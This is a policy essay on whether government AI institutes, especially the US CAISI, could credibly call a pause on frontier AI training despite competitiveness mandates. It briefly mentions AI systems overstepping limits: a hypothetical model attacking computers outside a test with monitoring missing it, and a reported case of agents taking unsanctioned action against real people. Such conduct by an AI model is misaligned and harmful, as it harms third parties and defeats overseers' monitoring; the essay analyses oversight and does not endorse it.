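# National competitiveness mandates and the neutrality of government AI institutes

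## What it would mean for a government institute to call a pause

Government AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on the risks. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Some proposals for slowing AI development need a trusted body to announce when every developer must stop, and these institutes are natural candidates because they employ people who can test the models. Some of them also have a duty to national security and to their own country's industry. The Trump administration gave CAISI its present focus, which includes enhancing US competitiveness, in June 2025, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin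 Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. (CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, around the time that President Trump, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported, directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

Suppose CAISI announces that developers must stop all large training runs in which AI agents do most of the work of designing the next model, until the developers can show that they can monitor those agents. CAISI has no power to order a halt, so the announcement's effect would depend largely on how people interpret it.

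An American firm with such a run under way can compare the finding with its own tests. It may well agree with the finding but still want to know whether its competitors will stop too. A Chinese firm can test its own models but not the American ones the finding is based on, and the request comes from an agency of a country that gains if Chinese firms fall behind. A voter can't run any tests, so she has to judge the announcement by who runs CAISI, who benefits from the halt, and whether the people she already trusts take it seriously.

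### Models, evaluations and pause calls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Training is the long computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers can use a model inside the company long before they release it, so a halt on releases alone would still let a company use an unreleased model to build the next one.

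An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it tends to do without exact instructions on how to behave. Evaluators might give a model some software and record whether it finds and exploits a flaw, or place a forbidden system within its reach and see whether it stays away. CAISI runs such tests under agreements with five companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, the two older agreements had been renegotiated to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the President's AI action plan, so the terms of the institute's access to the models already follow government policy.

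A pause call is a public finding that developers should stop some training or release until a stated condition is met, whether or not the finding has legal force. It can be much narrower than a halt to all AI development. The call requires a judgment that an evaluation can't make on its own. If a test shows that a model breaks into a certain kind of network in three attempts out of ten, for example, somebody still has to decide whether that rate is too high.

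### Why developers want an outside signal

A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping but removes only its own share of the danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately" but would mostly change who the front-runner is. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and complained two months later that it had done so "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards.

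Each company therefore wants an outside signal that reaches its rivals at the same moment. How much a signal can achieve depends on what the rivals want. If every developer would rather stop together than race together, and would keep its word once the others had stopped, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. They need a common moment to stop and some confidence that the others will act on it, and a respected public announcement supplies a good part of both. If each developer instead does best by carrying on while the rest stop, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. An announcement alone does not change that, because the developers also need inspection and a penalty for cheating.

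Anthropic's essay has elements of both. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. But it also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", since whoever continues could inherit the lead, and notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accordingly treated the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. If that reading is right, a working pause needs both a trusted institute and verification, and even a perfectly neutral CAISI would supply only the trusted institute.

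There is still a case for having a government institute, rather than the companies themselves, call a pause. The institute sells no models. It sees the products of several competitors, which no competitor does, and a legislature can attach consequences to its findings. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed US framework, adds that government-run assessment could be faster than a private assessment industry built from nothing, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

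### What the companies asked for in 2026

Neither Anthropic in June nor OpenAI in November named a government institute as the judge.

Anthropic argued that humanity would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, so that alignment research (making AI systems behave as their makers intend) and social institutions could keep up. Its main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. It said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The pause would also have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but Anthropic did not propose answers to any of these.

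OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers commit to common limits on capability, and cross them only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, endorsed the idea. Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November OpenAI adopted the scheme as a company position, saying that progress past successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. It called how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence a question "that society must answer", but did not identify anyone who could make that decision.

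The proposed yardstick shows why somebody has to. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the word fragment that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* fragments is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one tenth would score 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models score lower. The score depends on which text the tester chooses and on how the model splits text into fragments. Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. The report adds that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code and that outsiders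 cannot verify them. A threshold based on this measure would be of little use until an outside party ran the same test on every company's model. OpenAI also accepted that the interpretation of any standard would "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but did not propose who should make that judgment.

OpenAI had come closer earlier in the year to saying who would decide on a pause. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing as the company's head of global affairs, asked governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". He pointed to OpenAI's Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI, apparently the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology had reviewed in June. That framework requires CAISI to evaluate a model before release. But CAISI cannot block the release, whatever it finds, and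 if it misses its deadline the developer may go ahead.

Anthropic's position also became more specific, and on one point it seems to have reversed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", less than six months after his company had asked for the option. He nonetheless wants the law to slow development down. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he proposed that government bodies or third parties test models, that authorities be able to block a release or deployment that poses unacceptable risks, and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The last of his five principles would allow training itself to be blocked if a model's capabilities pass certain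 limits and its safeguards have not kept pace, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Such a block fits the definition of a pause call given above. Amodei rejects an open-ended halt for the whole field but accepts a conditional stop for particular models, which would still require somebody to declare that the condition has been met.

Pressure for such a mechanism also came from inside the laboratories. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees, including chief scientists and co-founders of the leading companies, asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal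 legislation had "largely stalled" by the end of November, though the Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

### Neutral between whom?

Neutrality means applying the same test and the same consequence whichever firm or country is affected. An institute can be neutral in one respect but not another, so it helps to consider each separately.

*Between domestic firms.* CAISI would not be neutral if it excused a company with friends in the White House or wrote its threshold around one company's methods. OpenAI seems to have had the second problem in mind when it asked for standards that accommodate different technical approaches and are applied consistently. But even an even-handed rule can affect firms unequally. If everyone stops on the same day, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the halt lasts. If the threshold is just above the leader's current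 model, the leader reaches it first and the others gain time to catch up. Critics of Amodei's proposals raised a related worry, that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. An institute cannot remove these effects, but it can at least publish the test before anyone knows which firms will fail it.

*Between countries.* The American proposals are in tension. Anthropic's June essay required laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Amodei's November essay paired rules at home with stricter controls on exports to China, and he urged Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported. His reasoning is coherent, since export controls preserve the American lead and a secure lead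 gives American companies time to be careful. But it also openly favors the United States. The plan gains time for caution partly by holding China back, and a Chinese developer asked by Washington to pause will know this.

An institute could treat every company and country alike and still lean towards letting training runs go ahead or towards stopping them. Let *p* be the chance that a run ends in disaster, *L* the loss if it does, and *H* the loss from a halt that would prevent it. Halting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/*L*. Someone who thinks the disaster would be fifty times worse than the halt will stop the run once the risk passes 2 per cent, while someone who thinks it would be only five times worse will wait until the risk passes 20 per cent. If both agree that the risk is 10 per cent, they will still give opposite advice.

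A competitiveness mandate, meaning an instruction to help one's own industry lead, makes *C* look larger in this calculation. CAISI also belongs to a government whose President has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and has set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Others would set *C*/*L* very differently. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI, and some safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No value of the ratio is neutral, but an institute can state the one it uses and keep to it when the run belongs to a national champion.

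### True, believed, obeyed

People who ask whether a pause call would "work" may be asking whether the finding behind it is true, whether its audience believes the finding, or whether developers obey the call, and these questions can have different answers.

Whether the finding is true depends on the tests and on what the model would actually do, not on the tester's motives. But those motives strongly affect whether people believe the finding, as the reception of Anthropic's June essay showed. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars, only days before it called for the industry to slow down. That timing is no evidence about whether AI systems will soon build their successors, but it gives readers who cannot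 inspect the models a reason to discount what the company says about them. CAISI has no shares to sell, but foreign readers can cite its competitiveness mandate as a reason to discount its findings.

A government can legally compel a company to follow an order it disagrees with. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model on national security grounds. Anthropic disputed the decision but complied, even suspending the model for all customers. Such an order applies only within the government's jurisdiction, though, and a Chinese developer not subject to one would have to be persuaded.

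Companies might believe an institute's call for a pause and still not follow it, which is the more worrying combination and perhaps the more likely one. Anthropic's own essay described the danger of self-improving AI at length but made any pause by the company conditional on what its rivals did. Amodei has since delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, so a company can take some precautions alone, but six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended halt. The public might also value safety without supporting a halt. A poll cited by Tom's Hardware found that 79 per cent of Americans consider AI safety more important than having frontier models, but it doesn't show whether they would believe CAISI if it told them that safety now required a halt, or support the halt once it began to hurt them.

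## What the institutes are told to do

How people interpret a call for a pause from CAISI will depend partly on what the US government has told CAISI to do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued those instructions on 3 June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six duties. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure.

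Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, and that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally obliged to listen to it. A later commerce secretary could rewrite the list of duties as easily as Lutnick wrote it. The list is still the best guide to what CAISI's staff would have to weigh before telling American companies to stop.

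### The six duties

Lutnick made CAISI the government's "primary point of contact" for industry on testing and research related to commercial AI. This role serves industry, and that influences the duties that fall under it.

CAISI works with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and NIST staff help industry write voluntary standards. This is mostly risk measurement, with some assistance to industry. The work continues, and NIST now lists key practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation among the center's publications. A call for a pause would need such guidance, because "stop until you can monitor your agents" means little until somebody has defined adequate monitoring.

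CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. A call for a pause would most naturally come from this work, and CAISI has the access needed to carry it out. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed.

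Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Recursive self-improvement, Anthropic's main worry, is not among the examples. The words "such as" leave room for it, but "demonstrable" makes it harder to include. An evaluator can demonstrate that today's model does much of the work of AI research, but the feared harm would come from a later model that nobody has built.

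*The state of competition.* CAISI assesses the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. This can be called national security work, but it is also close to market research. It overlaps with safety testing too, since NIST said that one purpose of the testing agreements was to gain a clear understanding of international competition. CAISI can therefore use the same access to find dangers in American models and to measure the American lead. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, mentions seventeen further tasks under the President's AI action plan, including analysis of global competition, and describes CAISI as "focused on impact in the national interest".

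*Adversaries' systems.* CAISI looks for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider trigger harmful behavior. This is a national security duty and a reasonable one, since American companies do run Chinese models. It is also lopsided. Lutnick's statement does promise to identify vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so American models don't escape scrutiny, but CAISI has no matching duty to look for covert malicious behavior in them. That falls short of neutrality. (CAISI's stand-alone model assessments since 2025 appear to have covered only Chinese models.)

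*Coordination.* CAISI develops and runs evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This again serves national security, and it gives CAISI expertise on weapons that a standards agency would otherwise lack. But some of these partners may want to use a dangerous capability themselves, or to classify what CAISI learns about it.

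*American interests abroad.* The last duty plainly advances American industry. CAISI is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards.

If several countries enforced a pause, it would be regulation in each of them. Suppose the European Union wrote a capability threshold into law and American companies were the first to reach it. CAISI would have to decide whether it had a duty to resist the rule. The wording of its instructions would let it accept a halt it had found necessary, since such a halt could hardly count as "unnecessary". But CAISI would then be judging whether the rule was necessary while under instructions to protect the companies the rule restrains.

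The duty on standards affects a pause just as directly, because any pause threshold is a standard. Somebody has to choose the test's tasks, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards stay on. Developers in different countries would need to accept the same choices, but a CAISI official negotiating them would be under instructions that the American version should prevail. An official who accepted a better test designed by Chinese or European scientists would have to justify that decision at home.

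Sorted this way, two of the duties are mainly about measuring risk, three serve national security, and one advances industry. This count understates the commercial element. National security can be a reason for a halt, since a model that escapes its developer's control may well harm Americans first. It is much harder to think of a case where guarding against foreign regulation would be a reason for a halt.

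### American leadership before 2025

Lutnick's statement may not explain all of this, and the earlier institute was not necessarily neutral, although its founding language was different. In 2023 the Biden administration told NIST to create a consortium of outside partners for the institute, in support of "safe and trustworthy AI", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). About 200 partners had joined when it launched in 2024. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name as well, and said the group would concentrate on innovation and adoption.

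But American leadership was already an aim. On 20 November 2024 the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The taskforce included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency, the Energy Department and ten national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Its members would test models for dangers in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented the work as advancing the government's imperative "to maintain American leadership in AI development" and keeping adversaries from misusing American innovation. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, said the institute would help to harness AI "for the betterment of the American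 people and American business".

In 2024, a Chinese developer could have objected to a call for a pause on much the same grounds as today. The taskforce also continued after the change of government and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, so this part of the mandate has carried over.

Observers disagreed about how much the 2025 statement changed. A week before the statement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft kept most of the agency's old responsibilities, including international engagement. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie published for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, welcoming the final version as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

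Carson was right about the testing, but he passed over the international role, which seems to have changed most. When TRAINS was announced, the United States was about to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where governments could compare their methods. Seven months later, CAISI had a written duty to protect American technology from those governments' rules. Leadership had been a reason to test well, and Lutnick added a separate task that could conflict with acting on the results.

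### The renaming of autumn 2026

CAISI's name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump signed the order on federal terminology in late September, and by the 30th NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. The broadcaster CNA used the name CAISSI on 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the center took its new name in late September or early October.

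The center's mission did not change with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it appeared online in late November, lists the same six duties in the same order as a March 2026 copy of the center's page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*. NIST only replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout. An earlier edit had also changed the wording slightly. The 2025 statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as CAISI's partner on standards, but by March the page referred only to "NIST staff". Both edits kept the duties on foreign regulation and on US dominance of standards.

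The new vocabulary could still make a call for a pause ambiguous. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order applies the term to everything that federal law already counts as artificial intelligence. If the center announced a finding about a "super intelligence" system, a foreign reader would have to work out which meaning it intended. The order also gave officials 60 days to consider a new federal definition, which might eventually change what the six duties cover.

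### Institutes in other countries

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government described the institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety "for the public interest" and promised to make its work available to the world. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Neither text includes a duty to promote British industry.

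The British AI Security Institute's research is also more closely related to the dangers that prompted the calls for a pause. The institute studies how well AI systems can conduct AI research on their own, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. CAISI's mission list includes no equivalent work.

The British institute nonetheless sits close to the government's growth agenda. When Britain renamed the institute in February 2025, DSIT (2025), the science and technology ministry that then housed it, put the promise to "unleash growth" in the headline of its announcement. In July 2026 the Prime Minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to unlock AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation" (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government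 changes*, 2026). Two months later Jade Leung took posts at both the institute and the taskforce, though her taskforce role is security adviser (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Leung's position could help a warning reach the Prime Minister quickly, but it also puts the people who would issue the warning close to those whose plans it would upset. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

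The EU AI Office differs from both because it is part of a regulator, the European Commission. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine companies that refuse. The Act generally does not cover research and development before a model goes on the market, so the office could keep a model out of Europe far more easily than it could stop a training run in California. The office also has the job of fostering trustworthy AI in ways that strengthen European competitiveness and growth.

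South Korea was more open than most about the commercial purpose. It opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a state research institute. The new institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, described it as a partner that would help Korean companies remove risks to their competitiveness abroad, and said it was not a regulator.

| Institute | Parent | Stated purpose | Duty to promote industry | Power to compel developers |
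|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Act as industry's contact for testing and research; evaluate risks to national security | Yes: resist foreign regulation and secure US dominance of standards | None |
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | None in its own mission | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; foster trustworthy AI | Yes: support European competitiveness and growth | Yes, through the Commission: documents, evaluations, restriction or recall, fines |
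| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Evaluate and study the risks of AI | Yes: help Korean companies compete abroad | None |

All four institutes have some growth or national-interest duty if their parent bodies' duties are counted, though UK AISI comes closest to having none. It matters whether a duty appears in an institute's own instructions or only in its parent's. A minister who wanted UK AISI to protect British companies would be asking for something outside its stated mission, and the staff could say so, whereas a Commerce secretary who wanted the same for American companies could point to CAISI's own list of tasks. The Commerce Department also has a mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", and Transformer reported that some lawmakers had discussed moving CAISI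 to another department for this reason. The obvious candidates, Energy, War and State, would replace a commercial interest with a military or diplomatic one.

A competitiveness mandate also biases institutes in different directions depending on the country. Most of the companies at the frontier are American, so an American official with a duty to industry has a reason to be slow to stop them. A European or Korean official with a similar duty might be too quick, because halting the leaders gives domestic companies time to catch up. Skeptics in Washington could discount a call for a pause from Brussels, and skeptics in Beijing one from CAISI, for much the same reason.

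### A dangerous result on the leading American model

In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, with their safeguards disabled, averaged 28.5 steps. The American result is evidence of both a danger and an American lead, and CAISI could publish it comfortably because the headline was that the Chinese model had fallen behind.

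Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased American model four months ahead of its closest Chinese rival. With its safeguards off, the model completes the whole attack in all ten attempts. In three of them it goes on to attack computers outside the exercise, and the developer's monitoring misses two of the three. CAISI's evaluators conclude that the developer should stop training the successor until its monitoring can catch such behavior.

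Several duties give them reasons to publish. The result concerns a demonstrable cybersecurity risk, and such risks are central to CAISI's remit. The duty to write guidelines gives them a reason to tell other developers that this kind of monitoring fails. Even the duty to promote American dominance of standards can support publication, since foreign governments are more likely to adopt tests from an institute that visibly applies them to its own country's best model.

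The reasons for silence are more immediate. CAISI depends on voluntary access, and a developer embarrassed by one report may be slower to hand over its next model. EU regulators could cite the finding to keep the model off the European market, and CAISI has a duty to guard against that restriction if it thinks it unnecessary. The intelligence agencies may want the details classified, either to keep them from attackers or to use the capability themselves. And an official who tracks international competition will notice that China would learn from the report that the leading American company may be about to stop.

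None of the six duties requires CAISI to warn the public. It could give the developer a private report, brief other agencies and then say it had fulfilled all six. It could also publish the perfect score as proof of American leadership and omit the monitoring failure, which would mislead readers about the model even though every published sentence was true.

The harm a halt would do to American competitiveness depends on how long it lasts and who joins. If only the American company stops and its Chinese rival keeps its pace, a four-month lead shrinks by one month for each month of the halt. A halt of 60 to 90 days, the length of the wait Amodei proposed, would leave a lead of one to two months. A six-month halt would put the American company two months behind. If the Chinese company also stops, the lead stays at four months however long the halt lasts.

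So a competitiveness mandate doesn't have to turn CAISI against every pause, but it does give CAISI a reason to prefer pauses that are short or that China joins. Chinese developers can't respond to a finding they haven't seen. If CAISI kept the finding private, it would protect the American lead in the short run but give up the best chance of a pause that leaves that lead intact.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has shown that a government institute can publish an awkward result. It disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The comparison with CAISI is imperfect, because UK AISI was exposing a failure in its own testing and had no national champion to protect. Developers also publish UK AISI's findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos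 and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI's evaluators might not be able to choose whether to publish an awkward result. Transformer also reported that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, although assessments of Chinese models have appeared since.

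## Who directs the US center and controls what it publishes

CAISI's evaluators work for a director, who reports to the head of NIST. The head of NIST reports to the Commerce Secretary, who reports to the President. Any of these people can keep a finding from the public. Two White House officials outside this chain now also have a say.

### From a test result to a public statement

Suppose a CAISI evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring missed an American model's attacks on outside computers. One obstacle to publishing the finding is that the developer lent CAISI the model voluntarily. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The evaluator can write up the result, decide how strongly to word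 it and argue for publication. She may also have influential colleagues, such as Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But none of CAISI's six duties entitles her to publish if a superior objects.

The director, the head of NIST and the Commerce Secretary can each hold a report back, ask for changes or send it on. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, Transformer reported. The White House is formally the last to review a report, but it can intervene earlier. In 2026 it forced out one director, and its officials helped halt all of CAISI's model reports.

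Since July, Arvind Raman has been both head of NIST and acting director of CAISI. One fewer person can therefore refuse to publish CAISI's findings, and CAISI has no one whose main job is to argue for them.

### The directors and the budget

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Slashdot (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account, which relies on anonymous sources. Officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. One source said nobody had briefed some senior White House figures on the choice.

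There is a reasonable argument against having a developer's recent employee test that developer and its rivals. But if the administration acted because of its fight with Anthropic, it applied a political test rather than a conflict-of-interest rule. Either way, later directors know that the White House can remove them within a week.

Chris Fall, a scientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, took over. He resigned on 20 July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), though *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said the appointment had been interim from the outset. Some in Congress believe the White House ousted him too, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. The department promised a permanent successor within weeks. On 8 November,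 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI still had none.

CAISI also has little money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the same report. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that UK AISI has almost six times that budget and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million. The shortage of money limits how much CAISI can test and makes any official who can find extra funding more important to its staff.

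### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave much of the responsibility for judging dangerous models to agencies other than CAISI. He had postponed an earlier version in May, hours before the White House was due to announce it. CyberScoop reported that the earlier version would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. The signed order cut this to 30 days. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the postponement to concerns that the order could hinder US competitiveness.

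The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs three bodies to build a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities": the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. The head of NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the NSA's director isn't required to consult NIST's head about designations. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

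The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners. These partners, which might include an electricity company, also get access before the public launch.

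The order ends this part with a disclaimer: nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A designation therefore obliges the developer to do nothing. The NSA could conclude that a model is the most dangerous it has ever seen, and the developer could still decline to share it and release it the next day, as far as this order is concerned. (Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill in November to make NSA reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.)

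The tests also measure only cyber capability, so a model that could design its own successor without adequate monitoring would come under the order only if it was also good at hacking.

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that the disclaimer doesn't cover export controls and that a model with this designation would be a strong candidate for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The government had given up a licensing system whose rules developers could at least learn, but kept a blunter power to intervene case by case.

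It makes sense to involve the NSA because few civilian agencies can match its expertise in cyberattacks, and because secret tests are harder for developers to train their models on. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classification also keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that nobody has to give Congress even an unclassified summary, and that outside researchers can't learn how the NSA set the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently. CISA, the civilian agency best placed to act as a counterweight, is weak. It has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

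By 4 August the framework was complete, and the White House did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that only the participating companies would see the details. The order had classified the benchmarking process but had no provision for keeping the framework secret, so withholding the framework was a separate decision. Companies that the White House had not invited to the meetings couldn't tell what terms their competitors had received. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

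### The halt on model reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story.

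The reported background was a security concern that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This concern has some force, because an attacker might learn from a detailed report on what a model can do which model to use and for what. But it is a better reason to withhold methods and examples than to withhold conclusions, because a conclusion such as "The developer's monitoring failed, and training should stop until it works" gives an attacker very little help.

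CAISI's later output fits the security reason poorly. In July it published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, which found that the Chinese model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Anyone could download Kimi K3, so the finding was at least as useful to an attacker as a similar finding about an American model kept on its developer's servers. The administration may have been more willing to publish bad news about a Chinese company. A more innocent explanation is that CAISI doesn't need a company's permission or owe it confidentiality when testing a model that anyone can download.

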